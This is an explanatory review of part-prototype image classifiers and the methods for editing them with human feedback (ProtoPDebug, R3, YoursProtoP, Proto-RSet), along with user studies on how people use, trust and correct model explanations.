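Part-prototype networks bring editable prototypes to image classification. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the first, ProtoPNet, which classifies a photograph in four steps:

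1. A stack of convolutional layers, the feature extractor, turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 positions holds a list of numbers that describes one patch.
2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The network finds the position closest to it and converts the squared distance d² into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
3. The final layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each class. During the first stage of training, the weight is 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others.
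4. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the totals into probabilities.

In one of their examples, a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 for its own species' head prototype and 1.447 for that of a Brewer's sparrow.

Training adds two terms to the usual loss. One pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the photograph's class, and the other pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other classes. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same class, so that people can see it. Finally, it fits the weights of the last layer.

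Suppose that a photograph of a puffin contains an orange square, and that a network has learned three prototypes. With ε = 0.0001, the scores are:

| Prototype | d² | Similarity | Weight for auklet | Weight for puffin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auklet's horn | 0.50 | 1.1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Orange square | 0.02 | 3.9 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Puffin's bill | 0.05 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 1 |

The total is 3.5 for auklet and 0.5 for puffin, so the network gives "auklet" a probability of 0.95. Deleting the square changes the totals to −0.4 and 2.5, so "puffin" gets 0.95 instead. In a trained network, deletion can do harm because the other weights were fitted with the square in place and may be wrong without it.

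### Retraining with feedback

Researchers have tried at least four ways of turning people's judgements about prototypes into a better network:

| Method | What people provide | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPDebug | Patches to forbid or keep | The whole network |
| R3 | Ratings from 1 to 5 | The prototypes, then the whole network |
| YoursProtoP | Two groups of patches | One prototype, which becomes two |
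| Proto-RSet | Prototypes to remove or require | The weights of the final layer |

ProtoPDebug, by Bontempelli and colleagues, shows the user each prototype next to the training photographs that match it best. If a match looks wrong, the program cuts out the patch and adds it to a list of forbidden concepts, for one class or for all. Patches that look especially good go on a second list. Retraining then uses two extra penalties. The forgetting penalty is the strongest similarity between a class's prototypes and its forbidden patches, averaged over the classes. The remembering penalty falls as the weakest similarity to the good patches rises. The user inspects the new prototypes, and the process repeats until none looks wrong.

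In a test with five bird species, Bontempelli and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of three. After three corrections, one for each square, the network performed as well as one trained on clean photographs. Another method, which penalises prototypes for responding to irrelevant pixels, didn't perform as well, even with pixel masks for every photograph.

Real backgrounds were harder to correct for, and the average F1 score on five species with misleading backgrounds rose only from 0.56 to 0.62. As with the dark corners in the skin images, correcting one confounder brought out another. When the user forbade a prototype of tree branches, the network learned one of a chain instead, which took another round to remove.

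The largest gain was on chest X-rays, where the network had to recognise COVID-19 in images from collections not used in training. F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54, though 0.54 is not necessarily a good score. If it refers to the COVID class, as F1 usually does in a two-class task, labelling every X-ray as COVID would score 0.51.

ProtoPDebug needs someone to look at the prototypes in every round. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, 2023) instead collects ratings once and trains a reward model to predict them. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, six workers rated each of 700 pairs, each made up of a photograph and the area a prototype highlighted. The researchers turned 500 of the ratings into 49,000 comparisons to train the model. In 90.1 per cent of comparisons between two unseen examples, the model correctly predicted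 which one people had rated higher. The researchers left out comparisons where the ratings differed by less than half a point, which makes the task easier.

The method, called R3, then has three steps:

1. Reweighing moves each poorly rated prototype towards patches with a high predicted rating. It maximises the sum of r/(100d² + 1) over the photographs of the class, where r is the predicted rating and d² the squared distance to the nearest patch.
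2. Reselection replaces the prototypes that are still bad with random patches from the same class that pass a minimum rating.
3. Retraining fits the whole network again with its original loss.

Reweighing cannot fix a prototype of the sky, because the patches nearest to it are all sky and all have low ratings. The method therefore needs reselection.

Across six versions of ProtoPNet, average accuracy on the bird photographs fell from 78.4 to 57.5 per cent after the first two steps and recovered to 79.6 after retraining. The share of the prototypes' strongest responses that were on the bird rose from 73 to 87 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy and interpretability conflict only until training has removed the shortcuts. The evidence for this is weak because the accuracy gain is small, one of the six networks did slightly worse, and the main comparison doesn't include a network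 that had the extra training without the new prototypes.

The ratings also measure something narrower than understanding. The instructions told workers to base the score on how much of the highlighted area overlapped the bird, then adjust it by a point depending on whether the body part was especially meaningful. Workers saw one photograph at a time, so they couldn't notice a prototype that matched a head in one picture and a wing in another. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and also warn that people may reject features, such as texture and contrast, that help prediction.

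*Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) presents YoursProtoP, which splits mixed prototypes of this kind and is built on a related network called PIP-Net. The user picks a prototype that seems to combine two concepts and sorts some of its patches into two groups, such as heads and wings. The program copies the prototype and its weights in the final layer. It then trains only the two copies, one on each group, with a loss of −log p, where p is the share of a patch that the network assigns to the right copy. Each patch's shares add up to 1 over all prototypes, so raising one copy's share of a head patch from 0.5 to 0.95 leaves at most 0.05 for the other. Patches that belong to neither group keep both copies from responding to everything.

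Checking hundreds of prototypes for mixed concepts is tedious, so the program suggests candidates whose patches form separate clusters in the network's internal representation. Michalski and colleagues report that splitting made prototypes more consistent without compromising accuracy on images of birds, cars and pets. In the user study, people confirmed that a prototype was mixed, sorted its patches and then judged the new prototypes. As in the experiment with shapes, a good rating mostly shows that people got what they asked for. Splitting also makes a confounder easier to remove, because deleting a prototype that mixes horns and orange squares would remove the horns too.

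### Choosing from many final layers

Retraining is slow and may not do what the user asked. Donnelly and colleagues avoid it by calculating a Rashomon set, a large set of good models, in advance and letting the user choose from it. The full Rashomon set of part-prototype networks is far too complicated to calculate, so their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the feature extractor and prototypes of one trained network and varies only the final layer. It also lets each prototype count only towards its own class. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, the final layer then has 2,000 weights instead of 400,000.

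The final layer is then a logistic regression on the similarity scores, and its loss has a single lowest point, w*. Near that point, the loss is approximately

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*)

H is a table of second derivatives, which describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The weights whose loss is at most θ form an ellipsoid around w*. The ellipsoid is long in directions where the weights can change without much effect on the fit, and narrow in the others.

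Two weights are enough to show how this works. Let h be the weight of an auklet's horn prototype and s that of the orange square, and suppose that the loss exceeds its minimum by

0.5(h + s − 2)² + 0.02(h − s)²

The best weights are 1 and 1. If the Rashomon set allows an increase of 0.1, it is a long, thin ellipse, because the fit again depends mostly on the sum of the two weights.

Removing the square restricts the model to s = 0, a straight line across this ellipse. Keeping h at 1 would increase the loss by 0.52, which is far outside the set. But at h = 2 on the same line, the increase is only 0.08, so the set contains a good model that doesn't use the square. With thousands of weights, the line becomes a flat slice through the ellipsoid. The slice is itself an ellipsoid with one fewer dimension, so the user can remove another prototype in the same way.

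Sometimes the slice misses the ellipsoid. If the square carried nearly all the information, for instance, the increase might be 0.02(h − 1)² + 0.5(s − 1)². Setting s to zero would give an increase of at least 0.5, whatever the value of h. The program reports that no model in the set omits the prototype, and the user can ask it to add random training photographs as new candidate prototypes.

The user can also require a prototype to have at least a certain weight. This requirement cuts off part of the ellipsoid, and what remains is no longer an ellipsoid, so the program applies such requests after all the removals.

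Donnelly and colleagues calculated the set in under 20 minutes for each of 18 trained networks, and removing a prototype took at most a few seconds. Accuracy held up when they removed as many as 100 random prototypes, but it also held up when they simply deleted the prototypes and refitted the remaining weights, so the method's main advantage over refitting is speed. The guarantee of good performance applies to the loss on the training data, so it is weak if those data contain the confounder. For this reason, they raised θ from 1.1 to 1.2 times the lowest loss for the network with coloured squares.

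### Laypeople and skin lesions

That network had 1,509 prototypes. Donnelly and colleagues asked people recruited through the website Prolific to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a coloured square. On average, the 31 participants in the analysis removed 80.8 prototypes and took 33.6 minutes. The researchers then used four methods to apply each person's removals. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

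| Method | Computing time in minutes | Change in accuracy in points |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Setting the weights to zero | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Retraining the final layer with a penalty | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |

ProtoPDebug had the best average accuracy, but its results varied so much that a result one standard deviation below its average would be a loss of nearly ten points. Proto-RSet's results varied far less, and it was about 45 times as fast. Retraining the final layer with a penalty was as accurate as Proto-RSet and took only four times as long, but a penalty doesn't guarantee that a removed prototype stays out.

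The researchers checked this for ProtoPDebug using the removals made by one participant who had found all the obvious cases. In the retrained network, 21 prototypes (6.3 per cent) still lay mostly on a square. With Proto-RSet, 7 prototypes (0.5 per cent) did, and the participant had overlooked all of them.

These results show that people can correct a model quickly once they know what is wrong with it. Participants knew which flaw to look for, and a coloured square is hard to miss. Even so, Donnelly and colleagues rejected 20 of the 51 people who completed the task, because they had either found at most 2 of 27 clearly confounded prototypes or removed more than 2 prototypes that came from photographs without a square. The figures therefore describe only the people who did the task reasonably well.

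More surprisingly, accuracy did not rise. The validation photographs had no squares, so a network that had learned to use bills and plumage instead should have done better on them. But Proto-RSet doesn't change the feature extractor, so deleting prototypes doesn't make it better at telling bills apart. A square prototype probably also has low scores on photographs without squares, so removing it has little effect there.

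The fixed extractor's responses can also depend on pixels outside the box, so a prototype that appears to show a head may still respond to a nearby square. Swapping the squares between species, as in the earlier logistic regression example, would have been a better test of the edits.

Donnelly and colleagues also edited a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven types. Of its 21 prototypes, 10 either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, and accuracy rose from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent with the remaining 12. For the tenth, the program displayed a warning that every model in the set required it. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent.

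They present the warning as protection against unreasonable requests, but the prototype looked confounded, so a request to remove it could be reasonable. The warning means that the other prototypes can't replace it on these data. If the confounder is also in the test photographs, accuracy will fall when the network stops using it, and a doctor may prefer to know that the network isn't fit for use. The warning is useful whether or not the request is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the prototype is sound.

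### When the network and people see different things

All these methods assume that people can tell what a prototype responds to by looking at it. This is true only if patches look alike to people exactly when they are close in the network's representation. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested both directions of this condition on three versions of ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*.

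The first test altered the pixels of test photographs so that a prototype of a bird's head would match some other part of the bird. Each pixel changed by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to notice. In one example, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the real head. The networks still classified the altered photographs correctly, so checking the predictions would not have revealed the error.

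For the second direction, they compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, a change people can barely see. On uncompressed test photographs of these species, the networks' similarity scores and accuracy dropped sharply. The networks had learned to use traces of compression, but the prototypes showed ordinary parts of birds.

The JPEG experiment raises the more serious problem for editing. Artificial noise of the first kind is a known weakness of neural networks and rarely occurs by accident, but a hospital could easily combine images from two sources with different compression. Bontempelli and colleagues base ProtoPDebug on the observation that confounders end up as visible prototypes. Differences in compression are a confounder that stays invisible, so a user would approve every prototype and leave the flaw in place.

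People also disagree with the networks on ordinary photographs. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers about six networks trained on birds, cars, and cats and dogs. Workers judged whether a prototype showed a relevant part, whether the region it matched in a new photograph showed the same concept, and which class the network would predict.

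| Network | Acceptable prototypes | Similar matches | Correctly predicted decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

Even for the best network, people saw the claimed similarity in fewer than half of the cases, and these were the prototypes that mattered most for the prediction. TesNet's results also show that a prototype can look good and still be matched poorly. Someone who checks only the prototypes, as participants in a quick editing session might, would miss these poor matches.

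The last column shows that people could usually predict the networks' decisions, which seems to contradict the other columns. But the explanation listed ten prototypes with a class number and a confidence level for each, and a participant could add these up without looking at the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision. For ProtoPool, that was 12 per cent of the bird photographs. The result shows that the final layer, which is the part Proto-RSet edits, is easy to follow, but not that people know what the scores going into it mean.

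*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of problems with prototypes. A prototype that showed a blackbird's neck matched eyes and beaks in other photographs. Five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe showed its neck. When the researchers rotated a photograph of a grebe by 25 degrees, one of its three closest prototypes was a piece of background from a photograph of another species. In their user study, people did not consider many of the prototypes useful.

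Editing is still useful. A prototype that lies on an orange square and reliably responds to orange squares is worth removing, whatever people think of the other matches. The mismatch matters most when a prototype looks fine, because people will keep it for a reason that may be unrelated to how the network uses it.

### Replies and newer designs

Hoffmann and colleagues do not reject prototypes in general, and they tried some remedies. Training on deliberately altered photographs made the networks more robust but less accurate. Donnelly and colleagues reply that Proto-RSet will work with any improved network, as long as the network's final layer still adds up weighted similarity scores. That is a fair defence of the editing method, but it leaves others to solve the problem of similarity.

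Some newer designs change how prototypes are shown to people. ProtoConcepts illustrates each prototype with several patches instead of one, which makes it easier to see what the patches have in common. Another method replaces the imprecise box with a pixel map, made by tracing a prototype's score back to individual pixels. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that these maps were more precise but not always clearer. For one duck, the box showed the back of the head while the map highlighted the beak.

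Other methods change the network. PIP-Net adds a training term that encourages each prototype to match patches that look alike to people, and its prototypes can only count in favour of a class. LucidPPN separates colour from other visual features so that people can tell whether a match depends on colour. YoursProtoP addresses the mixed prototypes that still occur in PIP-Net. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey, reports that researchers do not yet consider part-prototype models a valuable alternative to methods that explain an ordinary network after training.

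*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2026) combines the two approaches by making prototypes for an ordinary classifier that has already been trained. Each channel in such a network usually responds to a mixture of things. ProDG rotates the channels' values so that each new channel responds to one thing as purely as possible, where purity is the channel's value divided by the length of the vector of all the channels' values. If two channels have the values 3 and 4, the second has a purity of 4/5. A rotation that turns them into 0 and 5 raises this to 1. ProDG applies the reverse rotation to the final layer, so the predictions stay exactly the same.

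An image generator then produces pictures that make each channel respond as purely as possible. This requires no training data, so the method is attractive to hospitals that can't share patients' images. But a generated picture shows only one kind of image that triggers a channel. People still have to guess which of its properties the network uses, and traces of compression would be as hard to see as in a photograph.

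## How well people use explanations and correct them

Methods that rely on human feedback need people to recognise from an explanation that a model has gone wrong, and to supply a correction that improves it. A person may be able to do one but not the other. A patient may rightly distrust medical advice without knowing what the correct advice would be, and someone can outline a bird accurately without knowing how to tell an auklet from a puffin. Most experiments test only one of these abilities.

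### Impressions and behaviour

In QuickDraw, an online game, people draw an object and a neural network tries to guess what it is. Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, tested two kinds of explanation on 1,150 users. When the network failed to recognise a drawing, the game showed either training drawings of the object the user had intended or drawings from similar classes. Users who saw drawings of the intended object felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Drawings from similar classes did not always improve users' opinions of the system, possibly because they sometimes exposed the network's limits.

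These results all measure users' impressions of the network just after it failed. A user who thinks more highly of it at that point may understand it less well than one who has just discovered its limits.

People's impressions of explanations can differ from their behaviour, as van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating XAI*. They ran two experiments with 45 people each. Participants imagined having type 1 diabetes, and a fictitious system advised them to take more or less insulin than usual. One group saw a rule, such as the temperature at which the advice would change. Another group saw two past situations: a similar one in which the same advice had proved correct, and a different one in which other advice had proved correct. A third group saw no explanation.

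The first experiment tested whether people understood the system, and the second tested whether they used its advice well. In the table, the effect size is the share of the variation between participants that is associated with which explanation they saw.

| Outcome | Effect size | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the factor that decided the advice | 0.41 | Rules better than examples or nothing |
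| Predicting the advice in new situations | – | None |
| Feeling of understanding | 0.26 | Rules higher than nothing |
| Following the advice | 0.36 | Rules and examples higher than nothing |
| Making the correct decision | 0.08 | None |

People's feeling of understanding was unrelated to how well they predicted the advice (correlation −0.01). In the second experiment, participants who saw explanations followed the advice more often, even though the system was right only two thirds of the time and feedback during practice had shown participants its mistakes. Those who saw explanations also made slightly more correct decisions. A study with about 15 people per group will often miss an effect of that size, so it is too early to conclude that the explanations had no benefit.

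*HIVE* (2021) reports a similar problem with image classifiers, based on studies with nearly 1,000 participants. It compares two methods that highlight regions of an image, Grad-CAM and BagNet, with two part-prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The explanations made people trust even wrong predictions and did not help them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

Davoodi and colleagues object that the test in *HIVE* does not suit part-prototype networks. It splits the prototypes by class and hides the similarity scores, which the networks use to reach a decision. It also relies on fine-grained ratings, which vary a lot between people. The objection is fair, but hiding the scores tests whether the pictures themselves explain anything. People who see the scores can ignore the pictures, as they could in the study by Davoodi and colleagues.

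### Why examples help in some tasks and mislead in others

Two experiments with example-based explanations had very different results. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports the more encouraging one, in which 26 people, most with a technical background, made decisions while thinking aloud. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with an AI's prediction and an explanation. For eight cases, the explanation was a set of attributions. For the other eight, it was the two most similar training cases, each shown with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

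| Task | People alone | AI alone | With attributions | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 62.5% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

People given examples did better than they did alone, and better than the AI did alone. Copying the answer of the nearest example would have been right only 63 per cent of the time for income and 60 per cent for professions, so people were not simply doing that. Preferences were again a poor guide to which explanations helped, since 7 of the 11 people who preferred attributions did better with examples.

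The result is tentative because the gain over working alone was significant for professions (p = 0.04) but not quite for income (p = 0.07), and because participants had already seen every case once. No participants saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the study can't show how much the examples helped beyond the prediction alone.

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) included that comparison in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. Their 274 participants identified the species in 12 bird photographs using reference pictures. They then saw the suggestion of an AI that was right on 7 of the 12, and could change their answer. The examples were again the two nearest training images, but without labels.

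| Explanation | Accepted right advice after a mistake | Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Attributions | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

Examples made people more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Taken together, the two groups shown examples accepted right advice more often than the group shown attributions, and resisted wrong advice less often than the group shown no explanations. Both differences are statistically significant but imprecisely estimated. The drop in resistance to wrong advice, for example, could be anywhere between 1 and 25 percentage points.

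The labels probably explain much of the difference between the two experiments. The counts published by Chen and colleagues make it possible to check how people used them. The table combines both tasks:

| AI's predictions for the two examples | Decisions | AI right about the new case | People right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 126 | 74% | 9 of 33 |
| One right | 59 | 63% | 5 of 22 |
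| Both wrong | 23 | 0% | 20 of 23 |

Whenever the AI had misjudged both examples, it was also wrong about the new case, and people nearly always noticed. When it had judged both examples correctly, people missed most of its errors. Two misjudged examples were an easily understood and, in these cases, completely reliable warning, but the examples did not make people better at spotting errors in general.

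Participants in the bird experiment couldn't get this warning, because they didn't know whether the AI had classified the examples correctly. Choosing the nearest examples can also make an error look plausible. If a classifier mistakes an auklet for a puffin, it probably represents the photograph much as it represents certain puffins. The nearest training images will then be the puffins that look most like this auklet, and a person may take the resemblance as confirmation. The insulin examples were persuasive because they always included a similar situation in which the same advice had worked.

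Chen and colleagues explain other conflicting results in the same way. One earlier study found no advantage for examples over attributions, but it used only examples that the model had classified correctly, so they could not warn people that a prediction might be wrong. In *HIVE*, by contrast, people accepted fewer wrong predictions with prototypes than with feature-based explanations. They may have noticed that the prototypes did not resemble the image, especially since the researchers asked them to rate the similarity.

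Casolin and colleagues also tested forward simulation by asking participants to guess what the AI would suggest for four new photographs. When the AI was wrong and both examples came from the species it suggested, people with examples guessed its answer 34 percentage points more often than people with attributions. Two pictures of puffins help people predict that the AI will answer "puffin", but they don't show whether the bird is one, and examples had also made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

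### Choosing better examples

If people accept wrong predictions because the examples closely resemble the input, showing them more typical examples should help them notice the errors. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) tested this with 98 people and a classifier of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script meant to be unfamiliar to them. Participants judged 36 predictions, half of them wrong, by comparing each digit with three examples of the predicted class.

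One group saw the examples nearest to the digit being classified, while the other saw examples chosen for their similarity to a typical digit of the class, particularly in the regions that mattered most to the classifier. The second set of examples was further from the digit, so a wrong prediction was easier to see. The second group judged 70 per cent of the predictions correctly, compared with 65 per cent in the first, and took 12.9 seconds per item instead of 15.7. Trust in the system did not differ between the groups. The gain is modest, and the digits were clean and centred, unlike most photographs.

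Typical examples are less useful when the model predicts a number, because people have to work out how much each difference from the example should change that number. In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) borrow a solution from estate agents. Suppose a house is being valued by comparison with a $500,000 house that is 500 square feet smaller and three miles closer to the centre. If 1,000 square feet add $20,000 and each mile from the centre takes off $5,000, the adjusted price is $500,000 + $10,000 − $15,000 = $495,000. Their method makes such adjustments in small steps that follow the AI's predictions, since the value of extra space may change with the size of the house. In their user study, people were more accurate with adjusted examples than with unadjusted ones.

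### How good the corrections are

In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) studied the corrections people make, in two experiments with a total of 713 participants. Each participant saw blurred photographs of people, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found the face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The researchers scored the feedback by the share of the correct box that the participant's box covered.

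In the first experiment, 359 people checked 40 images. The classifier's boxes were right 60 per cent of the time. Its errors came mostly in the first half for one group, mostly in the second half for another, and were spread evenly for a third. The groups' average scores were 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75. Pesenti and colleagues describe the quality of the feedback as generally satisfactory.

Whether it was good enough to train on depends on how it compares with the classifier's boxes, which it would replace. Of those boxes, 60 per cent were perfect, 20 per cent covered a quarter of the correct area and 20 per cent missed it entirely, giving an average score of 0.65.

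| Images | Classifier's boxes | Participants' boxes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Easy | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Hard | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Box already right | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Box wrong | 0.13 | 0.69 |

People greatly improved the wrong boxes but also moved some of the right ones. On hard images, these effects roughly cancelled out, and leaving the boxes alone would have been slightly better. The blur and time limit made the task artificially difficult, but the result is still a reason not to assume every correction is right. A program could, for example, ask several people about the same hard image.

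The order of the errors had only small effects. People who saw most of the errors early were slightly less likely to accept wrong boxes on hard images. In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the classifier had been updated in between. Some saw many errors in the first session and others saw few, but both groups scored about 0.78 in the second session, which was the same for everyone.

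An earlier study, *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), gave more cause for concern. People who saw a system succeed first relied on it too much and made more mistakes, while people who saw it fail first underestimated it. But Pesenti and colleagues point out that these participants chose which items to inspect and could not correct the system's output. Someone who has to find the face in every picture must look at the evidence each time, which may weaken a first impression.

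In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) let people correct a system over several sessions and found no order effect on trust. But they varied accuracy only between sessions and measured only people's opinions. Pesenti and colleagues tested order both within and between sessions and recorded what people did, so their study is the best evidence so far for this kind of task.

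The classifier did not exist and nobody retrained a model on the boxes, so the experiments leave open the main question of whether the feedback would have improved a model. Finding a face also requires no special knowledge, and the instructions told participants what the right answer was. Someone who corrects a medical model has to decide whether a mark on the skin is a sound reason for a diagnosis, which is much harder than moving a box. The people who removed coloured squares with Proto-RSet also knew what to look for.

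### What giving feedback does to trust

Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) found that giving a system feedback made people trust it less and think it less accurate, whether or not it improved. This may be because people remember errors better when they have had to fix them.

The follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), describes three experiments with systems whose accuracy stayed at 80 per cent. In the first, 107 people checked whether a system had found the faces in photographs. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also redrew the system's boxes. Some believed that the system was learning from their feedback, but this belief made no difference.

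The abstract repeats the claim that feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but the new analysis supports it only weakly. The difference in trust was not significant, and the difference in perceived accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050). The only significant effect of redrawing boxes was that people thought the system had changed more for the worse, and redrawing explained about 4 per cent of the variation in that judgement. Two of the four groups came from the 2020 study, so the new analysis is not an independent replication.

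The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that counted most. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the classifications, and some also chose better words. Feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that choosing words is partly a matter of opinion, so people feel that they are shaping the system and not just repairing it. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in material, length and type of explanation. A borderline effect in one task and no significant effect in another are not good evidence that feedback affects people differently in the two tasks.

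People also saw changes that had not happened, which is more worrying for interactive training. In every group, perceived accuracy fell over the three rounds with photographs and rose over the three with text, while true accuracy stayed the same. In explanatory interactive learning, a person may have to decide when the model is good enough to stop training. The people who worked with text might have stopped because of an imagined improvement, so test data are a safer basis for that decision.

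### Editing an explanation together with the model

In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) present CoExplain, a program that explains a neural network's reasoning with a decision tree whose rules the user can edit. The program turns the edited tree into an equivalent network. On request, it can adjust the user's thresholds or rearrange the tree to improve accuracy, while staying close to what the user wrote.

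In a study with 43 people, those who could edit the rules understood the model better than those who could only read them. The researchers attribute this to the generation effect, people's tendency to learn better from what they produce than from what they read. Another explanation is that editing makes a model more like what the user already believes, so its answers would be easier to predict even if the user had learned nothing new. CoExplain's suggestions also reduced the number of edits and the time spent on them.

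In an earlier study for the same project, fourteen students wrote rules to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease, with more accurate rules available as a guide. Most preferred rules that made sense to them. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic".

### Whose judgement should guide the model

The students' preference is partly reasonable, because if the data contain a confounder, the rule that makes sense to them may be better even though it scores lower. But a rule can also make sense to someone because it matches a mistaken belief about heart disease. Only one of the 14 students was studying medicine, so few hospitals would want a model trained to match the group's preferences.

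Experts know which features could plausibly matter, but a persuasive explanation can still mislead them. Casolin and colleagues cite a study of bird identification in which experts were more easily misled when the examples fitted the AI's wrong suggestion. Experts can also prefer familiar reasoning to accurate reasoning, like the rheumatologist who put branches back on the decision trees. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022) warn in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* that users' experience can cause problems that designers do not anticipate.

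Laypeople are easier to recruit than experts, and they may be enough for tasks involving faces or coloured squares. Explanations can also help them where they know little. In the 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, the five participants who had done worst alone improved from 43.8 to 52.5 per cent accuracy when they were shown examples. But the AI alone was right 62.5 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by copying it. Asking more people helps when their mistakes are random, as much of the variation among crowd workers is, but not when most of them share a mistake, such as believing that a horned bill belongs to a puffin.

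The people a model affects are often missing from these studies. Some tasks, like sorting animal pictures in the pilot study of criticisms, affect nobody. But even in a study of medical advice, van der Waa and colleagues recruited people without diabetes, because patients differ in what they know about the disease and some have misconceptions. This made the experiment cleaner, but patients are the ones who would have to act on the advice. A patient may want to know whether a shorter walk would change the dose, while a doctor may want to know whether the rule fits the physiology, so an explanation that helps one may be of little use to the other.

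How much weight each group's opinion deserves depends on what the disagreement is about. Some disagreements are factual, such as whether a coloured patch beside a lesion is evidence for or against cancer. Experts are more likely to be right about this, but evidence from images in which the patch is missing or moved should override their opinion. Other disagreements are about what a model should be allowed to use. Some participants in the income task discounted predictions that gave heavy weight to gender. Gender may well help to predict income in such data, so a test of accuracy would not answer their objection. On these questions, the people the model makes predictions about have a claim to be heard whether or not they are experts.

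To study directly how much it matters who corrects a model, researchers could collect corrections to the same model from experts, laypeople and the people it affects, train a separate copy on each group's corrections, and compare the copies on data in which the disputed features have changed. None of these studies did this.
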